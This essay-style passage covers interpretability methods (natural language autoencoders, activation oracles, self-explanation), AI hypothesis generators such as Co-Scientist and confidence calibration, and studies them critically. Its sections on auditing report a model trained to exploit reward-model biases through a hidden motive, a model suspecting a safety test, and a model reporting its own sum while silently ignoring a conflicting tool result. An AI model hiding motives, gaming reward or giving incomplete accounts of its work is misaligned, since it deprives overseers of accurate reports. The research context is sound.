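They then scaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the strength was high enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Haiku 3.5.

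This shows that the description captured something that affects the output. But adding a pattern associated with mice might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula in the background instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of activation. This result is more convincing because the edited text did not contain the answer, but it is fragile because the researchers could not reliably reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

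The descriptions also include made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a description that quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. In another case, the verbalizer named a particular historical source when the passage was about Korean historical records in general. False statements were about as frequent at the end of training as at the beginning.

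Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and that statements that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements. All these results come from statements about the prompt, which readers can check against its text. The researchers could not run the same check on statements about what the model was planning or believed, which readers most want to verify.

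The best evidence for such statements comes from predictions that the researchers confirmed by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English question. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

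In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so a reader would assume that the number came from the tool. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, a slower method, and found support for it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

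### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into words, but it answers a question that the researcher chooses. Anthropic trained oracles on activations paired with questions whose answers were known, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. It then tested them on four auditing tasks. In one, a model had been trained to give clues to a secret word without stating it, and the researchers asked the oracle for the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of the four tasks, even though they had not been trained on activations from the altered models used in those tasks.

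Asking a question is convenient, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. Suppose a model's activations encode several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle asked for the user's nationality might infer it from those facts and report it as the model's conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. Better training data may help, though the gains so far are small. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), replacing web text with the target model's chains of thought raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.274.

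### Whether the words come from the activations

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could produce a sensible description by working out what the prompt was and then answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no further training. LIT trains the copy to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle is trained.

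They first tested the methods on a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control was right 64% of the time, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method reads anything from the activations that isn't already in the prompt.

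The researchers then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. The target learned these facts, which were not in the verbalizer's training data. Both methods scored zero on every kind of question. In a milder version, the researchers used ordinary attributes but shuffled them so that names no longer matched stereotypes. LIT had mostly been guessing country of origin from the names, and its accuracy fell from 72% with the usual pairings of name and country to 3% after the shuffling.

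They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer knew about the invented people and the target did not. The researchers argue that a faithful verbalizer should then score zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each question had at most ten possible answers, so a verbalizer that had learned the options would get about 10% right by guessing. Patchscopes also gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Even so, guessing alone can't easily explain LIT's top score of 45%.

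These experiments used small models and methods that predate natural language autoencoders, so they don't show that the autoencoders' texts are equally unreliable. But the source of the information is also unclear in one of the autoencoder's successes. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, using documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those biases. An AI auditor discovered this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, compared with less than 3% without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. When its texts mentioned known biases, that knowledge may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. A scientist who wants to know what produced a particular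 answer needs that knowledge to come from the activation, though an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the text either way.

Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom had helped invent these tools, tested whether the tools help predict what a model will do. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter a certain behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Agents with any of the three tools predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. The result was the same for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and an overnight search for better settings didn't change it.

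The texts influenced the agents' predictions, but the cases where they misled the agents offset the cases where they helped. The texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. When a change to the prompt altered the behaviour, the autoencoder's texts stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. So a text that mentions fibre thickness shows at most that the model represented fibre thickness, which is weaker than the rationale's claim that fibre thickness was the reason.

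### Whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can

Self-explanation would have a real advantage if models could observe something about themselves that outsiders can't, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. As described earlier, models' own explanations have a small advantage over those of other models, but this is only indirect evidence of privileged access.

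*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical definition in which a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever has not introspected, because anyone in the room could have done the same.

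Researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Google on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Models told to write a crazy sentence nearly always answered "high", and those told to write a factual one answered "low", whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance.

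This is good evidence against a particular claim of introspection, but temperature is an unfavourable test case. The software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities, so it affects the activations only through the words already chosen. Even a model with excellent access to its own activations could not read the temperature directly from them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models have privileged access to states that their activations do contain. They ran thousands of interpretability experiments on a model, then trained copies of it and other models to predict the results. In one task, the trained models predicted how the original model's answer would change if researchers replaced one of its activations. In another, they predicted how it would change if a hint were removed from the question.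 The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions when Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was the model being explained.

| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly matters. Without it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had arranged for the answer to change in about half. Qwen's advantage over Llama is also substantial, but at least part of it may not involve introspection, because a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer without the hint by simply answering the question.

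A third task suggests that the benefit comes instead from having activations similar to those being explained. The explainers had to describe what a feature inside Llama 3.1 8B responds to. A judge scored the model's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100. Two close relatives did as well, with the older Llama 3 8B scoring 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scoring 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Under the definition that Song and colleagues propose, this access is hardly privileged, because an outsider with a related model could do the same with a similar amount of computation.

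The most direct evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states comes from experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Models sometimes identify the concept, even without training for the task. Barez and colleagues review this work and conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. They also report that models can give contradictory answers when a question is reworded, and tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the questioner suggests.

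It is also unclear how far trained self-explanation carries over to new questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained on thousands of tested changes to realistic prompts. This training carried over further and improved predictions about hints it had not included. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking trained self-explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

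### Validating a readable account

When a language model writes a plain-language explanation of activations, the explanation can be plausible without being faithful, just like the rationale it is supposed to check. Readers may trust it too much because it comes from the model's internals. If the explanation and the rationale agree, that is weak evidence that the rationale is faithful, since both may come from the same prompt and general knowledge.

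Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about a model's internals on five points: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the account covers, whether it stays the same when irrelevant details change, whether the components it names are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. They warn that researchers in the field often reward explanations for being persuasive and tend to report favourable examples. Their scheme has no agreed thresholds, and applying all of it would take substantial resources.

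Even a smaller version of this check would be useful in a laboratory. Suppose a language model reads the records of 40 polymer films and recommends faster deposition. Its rationale cites fibre thickness, but the text an autoencoder produces from the model's internals mentions the dates of the experiments. A chemist might suspect that the model is relying on the dates, as in the earlier example.

She could first give the records to a different model and ask it to guess what the first one had relied on. If its guess also mentions dates, the autoencoder may have added nothing that wasn't obvious from the prompt. She could then run the autoencoder several more times, on the same word and on neighbouring ones, to see whether its text keeps mentioning dates. Neither check would show that the dates influenced the recommendation. To test that, she would have to shuffle the dates in the records and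 request a new recommendation, or alter the model's internal representation of the dates and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the recommendation changes in both tests but not after the random change, the rationale has left out something that mattered.

If the text doesn't mention dates, she can't conclude that the model ignored them. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than reading the transcript did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even for tokens right next to where the model wrote it. Running the autoencoder on every token is seldom practical, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

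The chemist also needs a model whose activations she can access. Anthropic has released its code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models, so a laboratory that runs one of those models can try all of these checks. With a commercial model, she can shuffle the dates and ask again, but only the developer can examine its activations.

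## From an explanation to a claim about nature

Suppose an AI system predicts that a polymer film will conduct well and gives the film's wide layer spacing as the reason. A chemist who comes to believe that wide spacing improves conduction can defend the belief in two ways. She can argue that because the model predicts conductivity accurately, and the explanation accurately describes how it does so, the explanation also describes the polymer. Or she can check the rationale as she would a colleague's argument, by reading the papers it cites, following its steps and running the experiment. Only the first defence requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, and the second usually gives her better evidence.

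### Why accurate prediction and a faithful explanation are not enough

Oh and Jin write the first defence as a chain:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

A phenomenon can be treated as a function *f* that turns conditions into outcomes. The trained model *h* approximates *f*, and the explanation *g* approximates *h*. Scientists can test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. But they want to know the causes and mechanisms behind *f*, and neither check compares anything with those causes and mechanisms. A circuit trace is more detailed than a SHAP chart, but it describes the network, not the phenomenon.

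Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each more favourable to the model than the last. The first is a real case from 2021, when DeGrave and colleagues examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the outline of the heart and the markers that show left and right. The networks did rely on the markers. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the networks' output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of equal size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks could use such details to tell the sources apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

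Wider testing exposed the problem in that case, but it can't in the second. Suppose that in every hospital, how staff position patients for X-rays correlates with the diagnosis. A model that uses positioning and one that uses signs of disease will then make the same predictions on every available image and get the same test scores. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but the records include no such patient. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward where staff position everyone the same way, and either would require some knowledge of the disease or the ward.

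In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and relies on nothing spurious. Suppose it models an old mechanical adding machine, which carries the 1. If the model instead combines a rough estimate with a memorised last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did (described earlier), a faithful explanation of the model will be a false account of the machine. If the model carries the 1, a faithful explanation will also be true of the machine. But a scientist who relied on that explanation would be right about the machine only by luck, because her evidence would have been just as good with the other model.

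Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a model can describe the phenomenon if scientists restrict the model in advance to the correct causal structure. But the scientists assumed that structure, so the explanation only repeats their assumption. Any detail they left open is as uncertain as before.

The argument is convincing for mechanisms, but it is less damaging to more modest claims about what would happen if somebody changed the conditions, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. A model that correctly predicts the result of every change is a good guide to those changes, whatever goes on inside it. The perfect model of the adding machine correctly implies that raising either number by 1 raises the total by 1. For this to work, the data have to show what happens when people intervene. Kunkel and colleagues' catalyst equations came from such data, because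 the team chose the amount of each ingredient and then measured the yield. Hospital records usually don't provide such data, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill they think the patient is.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example began in 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team developing algorithms to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, using records of which patients had died. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) recounts that one algorithm, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana's own model, trained on the same data, also rated these patients as low-risk. When the computer scientists asked physicians about the rule, they learned that the likely cause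 was the extra care doctors gave to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) adds that such patients were more likely to go straight to intensive care.

A 2015 study returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own term and adds the terms up:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + …

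Here *p* is the probability of death. Anybody can read the asthma term from the model, so the explanation is exact.

Some invented figures show what the term means. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and 5% of those with asthma, who get intensive care. With only the care that everybody else gets, 20% of the asthma patients would die. If the groups are otherwise alike, the model learns

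asthma term = log(0.05/0.95) − log(0.11/0.89) ≈ −0.85

This is correct for patients whom doctors treat in the usual way. For a comparison at equal levels of care, the term should be

log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.11/0.89) ≈ +0.70

The model therefore predicts accurately and the explanation is perfectly faithful to it, but the claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia is wrong, because asthma raises their risk. Testing the model at more hospitals would not reveal the error if they all treat asthma patients with the same urgency, so this case resembles Oh and Jin's second case. Physicians could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients.

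*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing readable models. In its pneumonia example, the editors removed the effect of asthma, so the model gave asthma patients an average risk. They call this edit conservative because the true risk may be higher than average. With the invented figures, the edit would raise the prediction from 5% to 11%, still well below 20%.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* criticises the 2015 study for a similar repair. The model had learned to predict who dies under usual care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Changing the terms that look wrong doesn't make the model able to predict that. Differences in care may also distort the terms that look right, and nobody will think to correct those. The readable model was still useful, because physicians could see terms to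 object to, which they couldn't have done with a black box that had the same flaw.

### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers of science distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which gives a cause that could produce a phenomenon, from a how-actually explanation, which gives the cause that does. Protection by asthma could have explained the low death rate, but the actual cause was probably intensive care.

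Oh and Jin take the distinction from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who compares neural networks to the highly idealised models that scientists have long used. Such a model can be false in many respects and still help people understand something. According to Sullivan, a neural network can provide how-possibly explanations without resembling its target, as long as something outside the network, such as a well-confirmed theory, links facts about the network to claims about the world. For the X-ray networks, medical knowledge provides a link between cloudy lungs and infection, but there is no such link between the marker for the left side and infection.

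Juan Durán, another philosopher, defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. A reliabilist would say the chemist is justified in believing that the next film will conduct well simply because the model's past predictions were right. Oh and Jin accept this reasoning for predictions but not for mechanisms. To extend it to mechanisms, a reliabilist would have to show that inferring them from accurate models usually gives the right answer. The X-ray networks and the pneumonia model are two reasons to doubt that it does.

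Oh and Jin add that a faithful explanation needs outside support even to count as a how-possibly claim worth taking seriously. It must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists understand better, or be testable by experiment. Most explanations of a chemical model meet the last condition, because they refer to something a laboratory can change. In practice, whether a claim is worth pursuing will depend more on what the test costs.

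Clioquinol clumps together, but the slightly changed version described earlier stayed dispersed, as the model had predicted. This test is good evidence that the change caused the difference between these two molecules, though it doesn't show why. The evidence would have been just as good if the explanation had completely misdescribed the model.

### Checking the rationale as an argument

The second defence generalises this point. A scientist can check, without involving the model, whether the sources cited in a rationale support it, whether its steps follow and whether the experiment comes out as predicted.

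A citation can fail because the paper doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the sentence that cites it, or because its own findings are wrong. Small error rates add up in a long document. If each of 20 cited claims has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Google's Co-Scientist, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one made-up claim deep in a document can invalidate all of it. According to the essay, finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise. The damage from an error depends on how much the conclusion relies on the claim. If the conclusion relies on only three of the 20 claims, it makes sense to check those three first.

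A successful experiment is also weaker evidence for the reason than it looks. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the reason is right) / P(result if a rival is right)

Suppose the rationale is that faster deposition improves the film by thinning its fibres, and a rival explanation is that it widens the layer spacing. Under either explanation, the probability of a better film is, say, 90%. Observing a better film then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1, which leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. To tell them apart, the chemist needs a result that is more probable under one than the other, such as how well a film conducts if it has thin fibres but narrow spacing. If good conduction in that film has an 80% probability under the fibre explanation and 20% under the rival, observing it multiplies the odds in favour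 of the fibre explanation by four.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist attempts some of this checking before a scientist sees the result. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes a set of agents, each a copy of the language model Gemini 2.0 with its own instructions. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent divides the work.

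A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. A reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. In its most thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, judges each separately, and then decides whether any faulty one is essential to the hypothesis. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses, and the new versions must compete with the old ones. A proximity agent groups similar ideas, and a meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms, which it adds to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), states that most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses.

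A ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time, using a debate of several turns for the leading ones, and picks a winner. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, on the system that chess players use. The expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

where *R* is the current rating. After the match,

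new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. A hypothesis rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1,400. With *K* at 32, a common value in chess, the lower-rated hypothesis would gain about 24 points by winning, while the higher-rated one would gain only about 8.

In chess the rules decide who wins, but here a language model decides, so a high rating means that a hypothesis tends to win arguments judged by that model. That is closer to plausibility than to truth. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings kept rising with more computation across 203 research goals, and that on 15 difficult ones Co-Scientist's ideas eventually outranked those of other models and the experts' own best guesses. These results show that the system gets better at producing ideas that its own judging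 model rates highly.

Judgements by people are less impressive. For 11 of the goals, the experts who had written them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts also gave its ideas the highest ratings in the comparison, 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

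They also measured how much the literature search contributes. They gave the reflection agent ideas that other scientists had already published, which should score low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A language model's unaided statement that an idea is new is therefore very weak evidence that it is. Search helped much less with telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agent rated a correct answer above an incorrect one about 64.3% of the time without search and 65.1% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models would probably do better, since the researchers used a small version of Gemini 2.0 for this test.

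The reviews also can't be better than the literature they draw on. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it may miss important work behind paywalls, and that it has few negative results to draw on because scientists seldom publish them. It can also repeat published findings that were wrong. Gottweis and colleagues list better citation recall and stricter fact-checking among the immediate improvements, and they want later agents to trace each claim to a specific figure or dataset. That would help a scientist more than a bare reference, because she could go directly to the evidence.

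### What the laboratories found

For the first laboratory test, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 drugs approved for other purposes for ones that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top candidates and chose five. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In most of the leukaemia cell lines, binimetinib halved cell viability at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, so success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in people. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

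The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. According to Co-Scientist's output, other scientists had already explored the drug's target, a protein called IRE1α, in this disease, but not with KIRA6. An oncologist can check this claim in the literature without knowing anything about Gemini.

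| Cells | KIRA6 concentration that halves viability (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill the leukaemia and spare healthy tissue. But there is hardly any difference for NOMO-1, and the other two leukaemias needed about five and ten times as much of the drug as the control cells. The result supports a narrower hypothesis than the original, namely that KIRA6 may suit leukaemias resembling KG-1a, which the researchers suggest are the more primitive, stem-like kinds.

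Neither experiment included drugs chosen at random or by another method for comparison, so it is hard to say whether three out of five, or one out of three, is a good result. Oncologists also made the selection both times, so some of the credit is theirs. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the cell tests as evidence for the particular hypotheses tested, but not as evidence that the drugs would help patients or that the software can carry out experiments by itself.

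A study of liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, did include a comparison. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in DNA packaging might contribute to the disease. It proposed three proteins to target. Gary Peltz of Stanford, the senior scientist, chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets, HDAC and BRD4, blocked the scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target didn't work and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices reduced the scarring.

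The difference between two out of three and none out of two is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny. If exactly two of the five targets were good and chance decided which, both would be among Co-Scientist's three in 3 of the 10 possible arrangements. The finding about the drugs themselves is much stronger, because the team tested three different drugs against BRD4 and all of them worked.

The study also shows how hard it is to test a rationale. Co-Scientist's rationale was that changes in DNA packaging help turn liver cells into the kind that produces scars. Vorinostat, the drug against HDAC, reversed 91% of the packaging changes caused by a scar-inducing signal, as the rationale predicts. But all five effective drug types that Guan and colleagues analysed reduced those changes, including three that act on other targets. The packaging may therefore have recovered because the scarring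 stopped. Guan and colleagues conclude that packaging changes play an important role in the disease, which is plausible, but this observation is consistent with the changes being either a cause or an effect of scarring.

A third test compared Co-Scientist with an unpublished discovery. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding out how certain packages of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. They found that the packages pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter new hosts. When the team described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first.

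The experiments were independent of the AI, so this is an excellent check on the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence of originality. Co-Scientist had the team's 2023 paper on how these packages take tails from viruses. The scientists had assumed that the packages could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer partly because it missed that supposed restriction. If so, its rationale may have contained no insight that the scientists lacked, even though the hypothesis was correct.

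Laboratories can also use AI systems to propose tests of mechanisms. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse described in *Nature*, suggested follow-up studies of how its proposed treatment works. Nature Asia reports that these studies identified possible new drug targets, though any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### A proof that a computer can check

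Mathematics is the only field where checking the argument can settle the matter completely. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and these govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized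 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No person has to follow the 17 million lines. Lean, the program that checks them, applies the same rules to a step whether it came from Claude, a mathematician or a random generator. The theorem would stand even if Claude had given a completely false account of how it found the proof. People still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. But the statement is short compared with the proof, and experts can read it.

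A checked proof doesn't necessarily help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, imagines a future in which machines make the discoveries and mathematicians are left to understand them and choose the questions. A readable rationale would be valuable to those mathematicians, who could judge it by whether it makes the proof clearer, even if Claude found the proof another way.

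Other kinds of argument are harder to check. Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a second component looks for flaws and sends flawed proofs back for revision. Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished problems in a challenge in February 2026. Such a verifier is useful, but it can miss an error that Lean would catch. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, can run each candidate and score it automatically, but somebody has to make a candidate catalyst and measure it.

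No check in the natural sciences rules out every way a hypothesis could be wrong. An experiment can contradict a hypothesis, but a result that matches its prediction leaves other explanations open, as in the liver study. Even a flawless derivation depends on premises that came from measurements. A scientist who has checked the sources, the steps and one prediction has good reason to take a hypothesis seriously, but far less certainty than a proof would give her.

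### When faithfulness still matters

Scientists often need to know how a model arrived at a suggestion because checking every one is rarely practical. Google DeepMind describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, because agents produce hypotheses quickly while cells still take time to grow. The oncologists in the leukaemia study tested five of 30 candidates. Their decision not to test the other 25 depended on the ranking, the rationales and their own judgement.

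In such cases it matters what influenced the ranking. When Gottweis and colleagues used a simple comparison between two hypotheses, the order in which the ranking agent received them affected the result. Having the agent simulate a debate reduced this effect. A rationale is unlikely to mention that a drug won because it came first, and checking the drug's chemistry wouldn't reveal this, since the chemistry may be sound. A laboratory can find such an influence by swapping the order and running the comparison again, which costs far less than growing cells for all 30 candidates.

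Scientists who intend to use a model on new cases also need to know what it relies on. A radiologist could check the X-ray networks' diagnoses at the original hospitals and find most of them correct. A rationale that mentioned only cloudy lungs might be true of every patient whom the networks correctly identified as infected. Neither would show her that performance would fall by half at other hospitals. A faithful explanation that mentioned the side markers would let her anticipate the drop, because she knows that markers have nothing to do with infection and that other hospitals use different ones. She could then reject the networks before anyone tried them on a new patient.

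## How confidence scores are produced and calibrated

A laboratory can test only some of the suggestions it receives, and a confidence score should help it choose. Suggestions marked 90% should work more often than those marked 60%, and about nine in ten of those marked 90% should work. Language models' scores often fail to meet one or both of these requirements, partly because of how software obtains them.

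### Four sources of a score

The first source is the model's token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look doubtful simply because they are long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Each *p* is the probability of one token given the text before it, and *n* is the number of tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. The score measures how probable the wording is. If a model splits its probability between "THF" and "tetrahydrofuran", two names for the same solvent, each name gets a low score even though the two together have nearly all the probability.

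Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids this problem. The software asks the model the same question, say, 20 times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If 16 of the 20 name the same solvent, the score is 80%. This takes 20 times as much computation as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 100%.

Agreement between different models is also limited evidence that an answer is correct. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rank laboratory experiments by their predicted outcomes. The models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.52, but with the measured results at only 0.33. A chemist who gets the same answer from three models therefore has less evidence for it than she would from three independent sources.

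The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This is called verbalized confidence, and it works with any commercial system. The model's answer is just more generated text, however, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. Still, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Training on human preferences tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated.

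The last source of confidence scores is a probe, a small model trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the main model's activations. This requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, also comes from a component trained to predict the model's accuracy.

### What the score refers to

In the earlier example, a system recommends faster deposition to make the fibres in a polymer film thinner, and reports 80% confidence. The chemist may read this as the chance that the next film will conduct better. It could also be the chance that faster deposition generally improves such films, a claim that one badly made film wouldn't refute, or the chance that the explanation about fibres is right. The chance that the prediction and the explanation are both right can't be higher than the chance that the prediction is right.

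Token probabilities and agreement usually concern the final answer. A probe predicts what its training labels recorded, normally whether answers to exam questions were correct. None of these scores applies to the rationale unless somebody has graded rationales. Verbalized confidence is more flexible, because the chemist can ask separately about the film, the reason and the experiment. She would still need past results of each kind to know how reliable the scores are.

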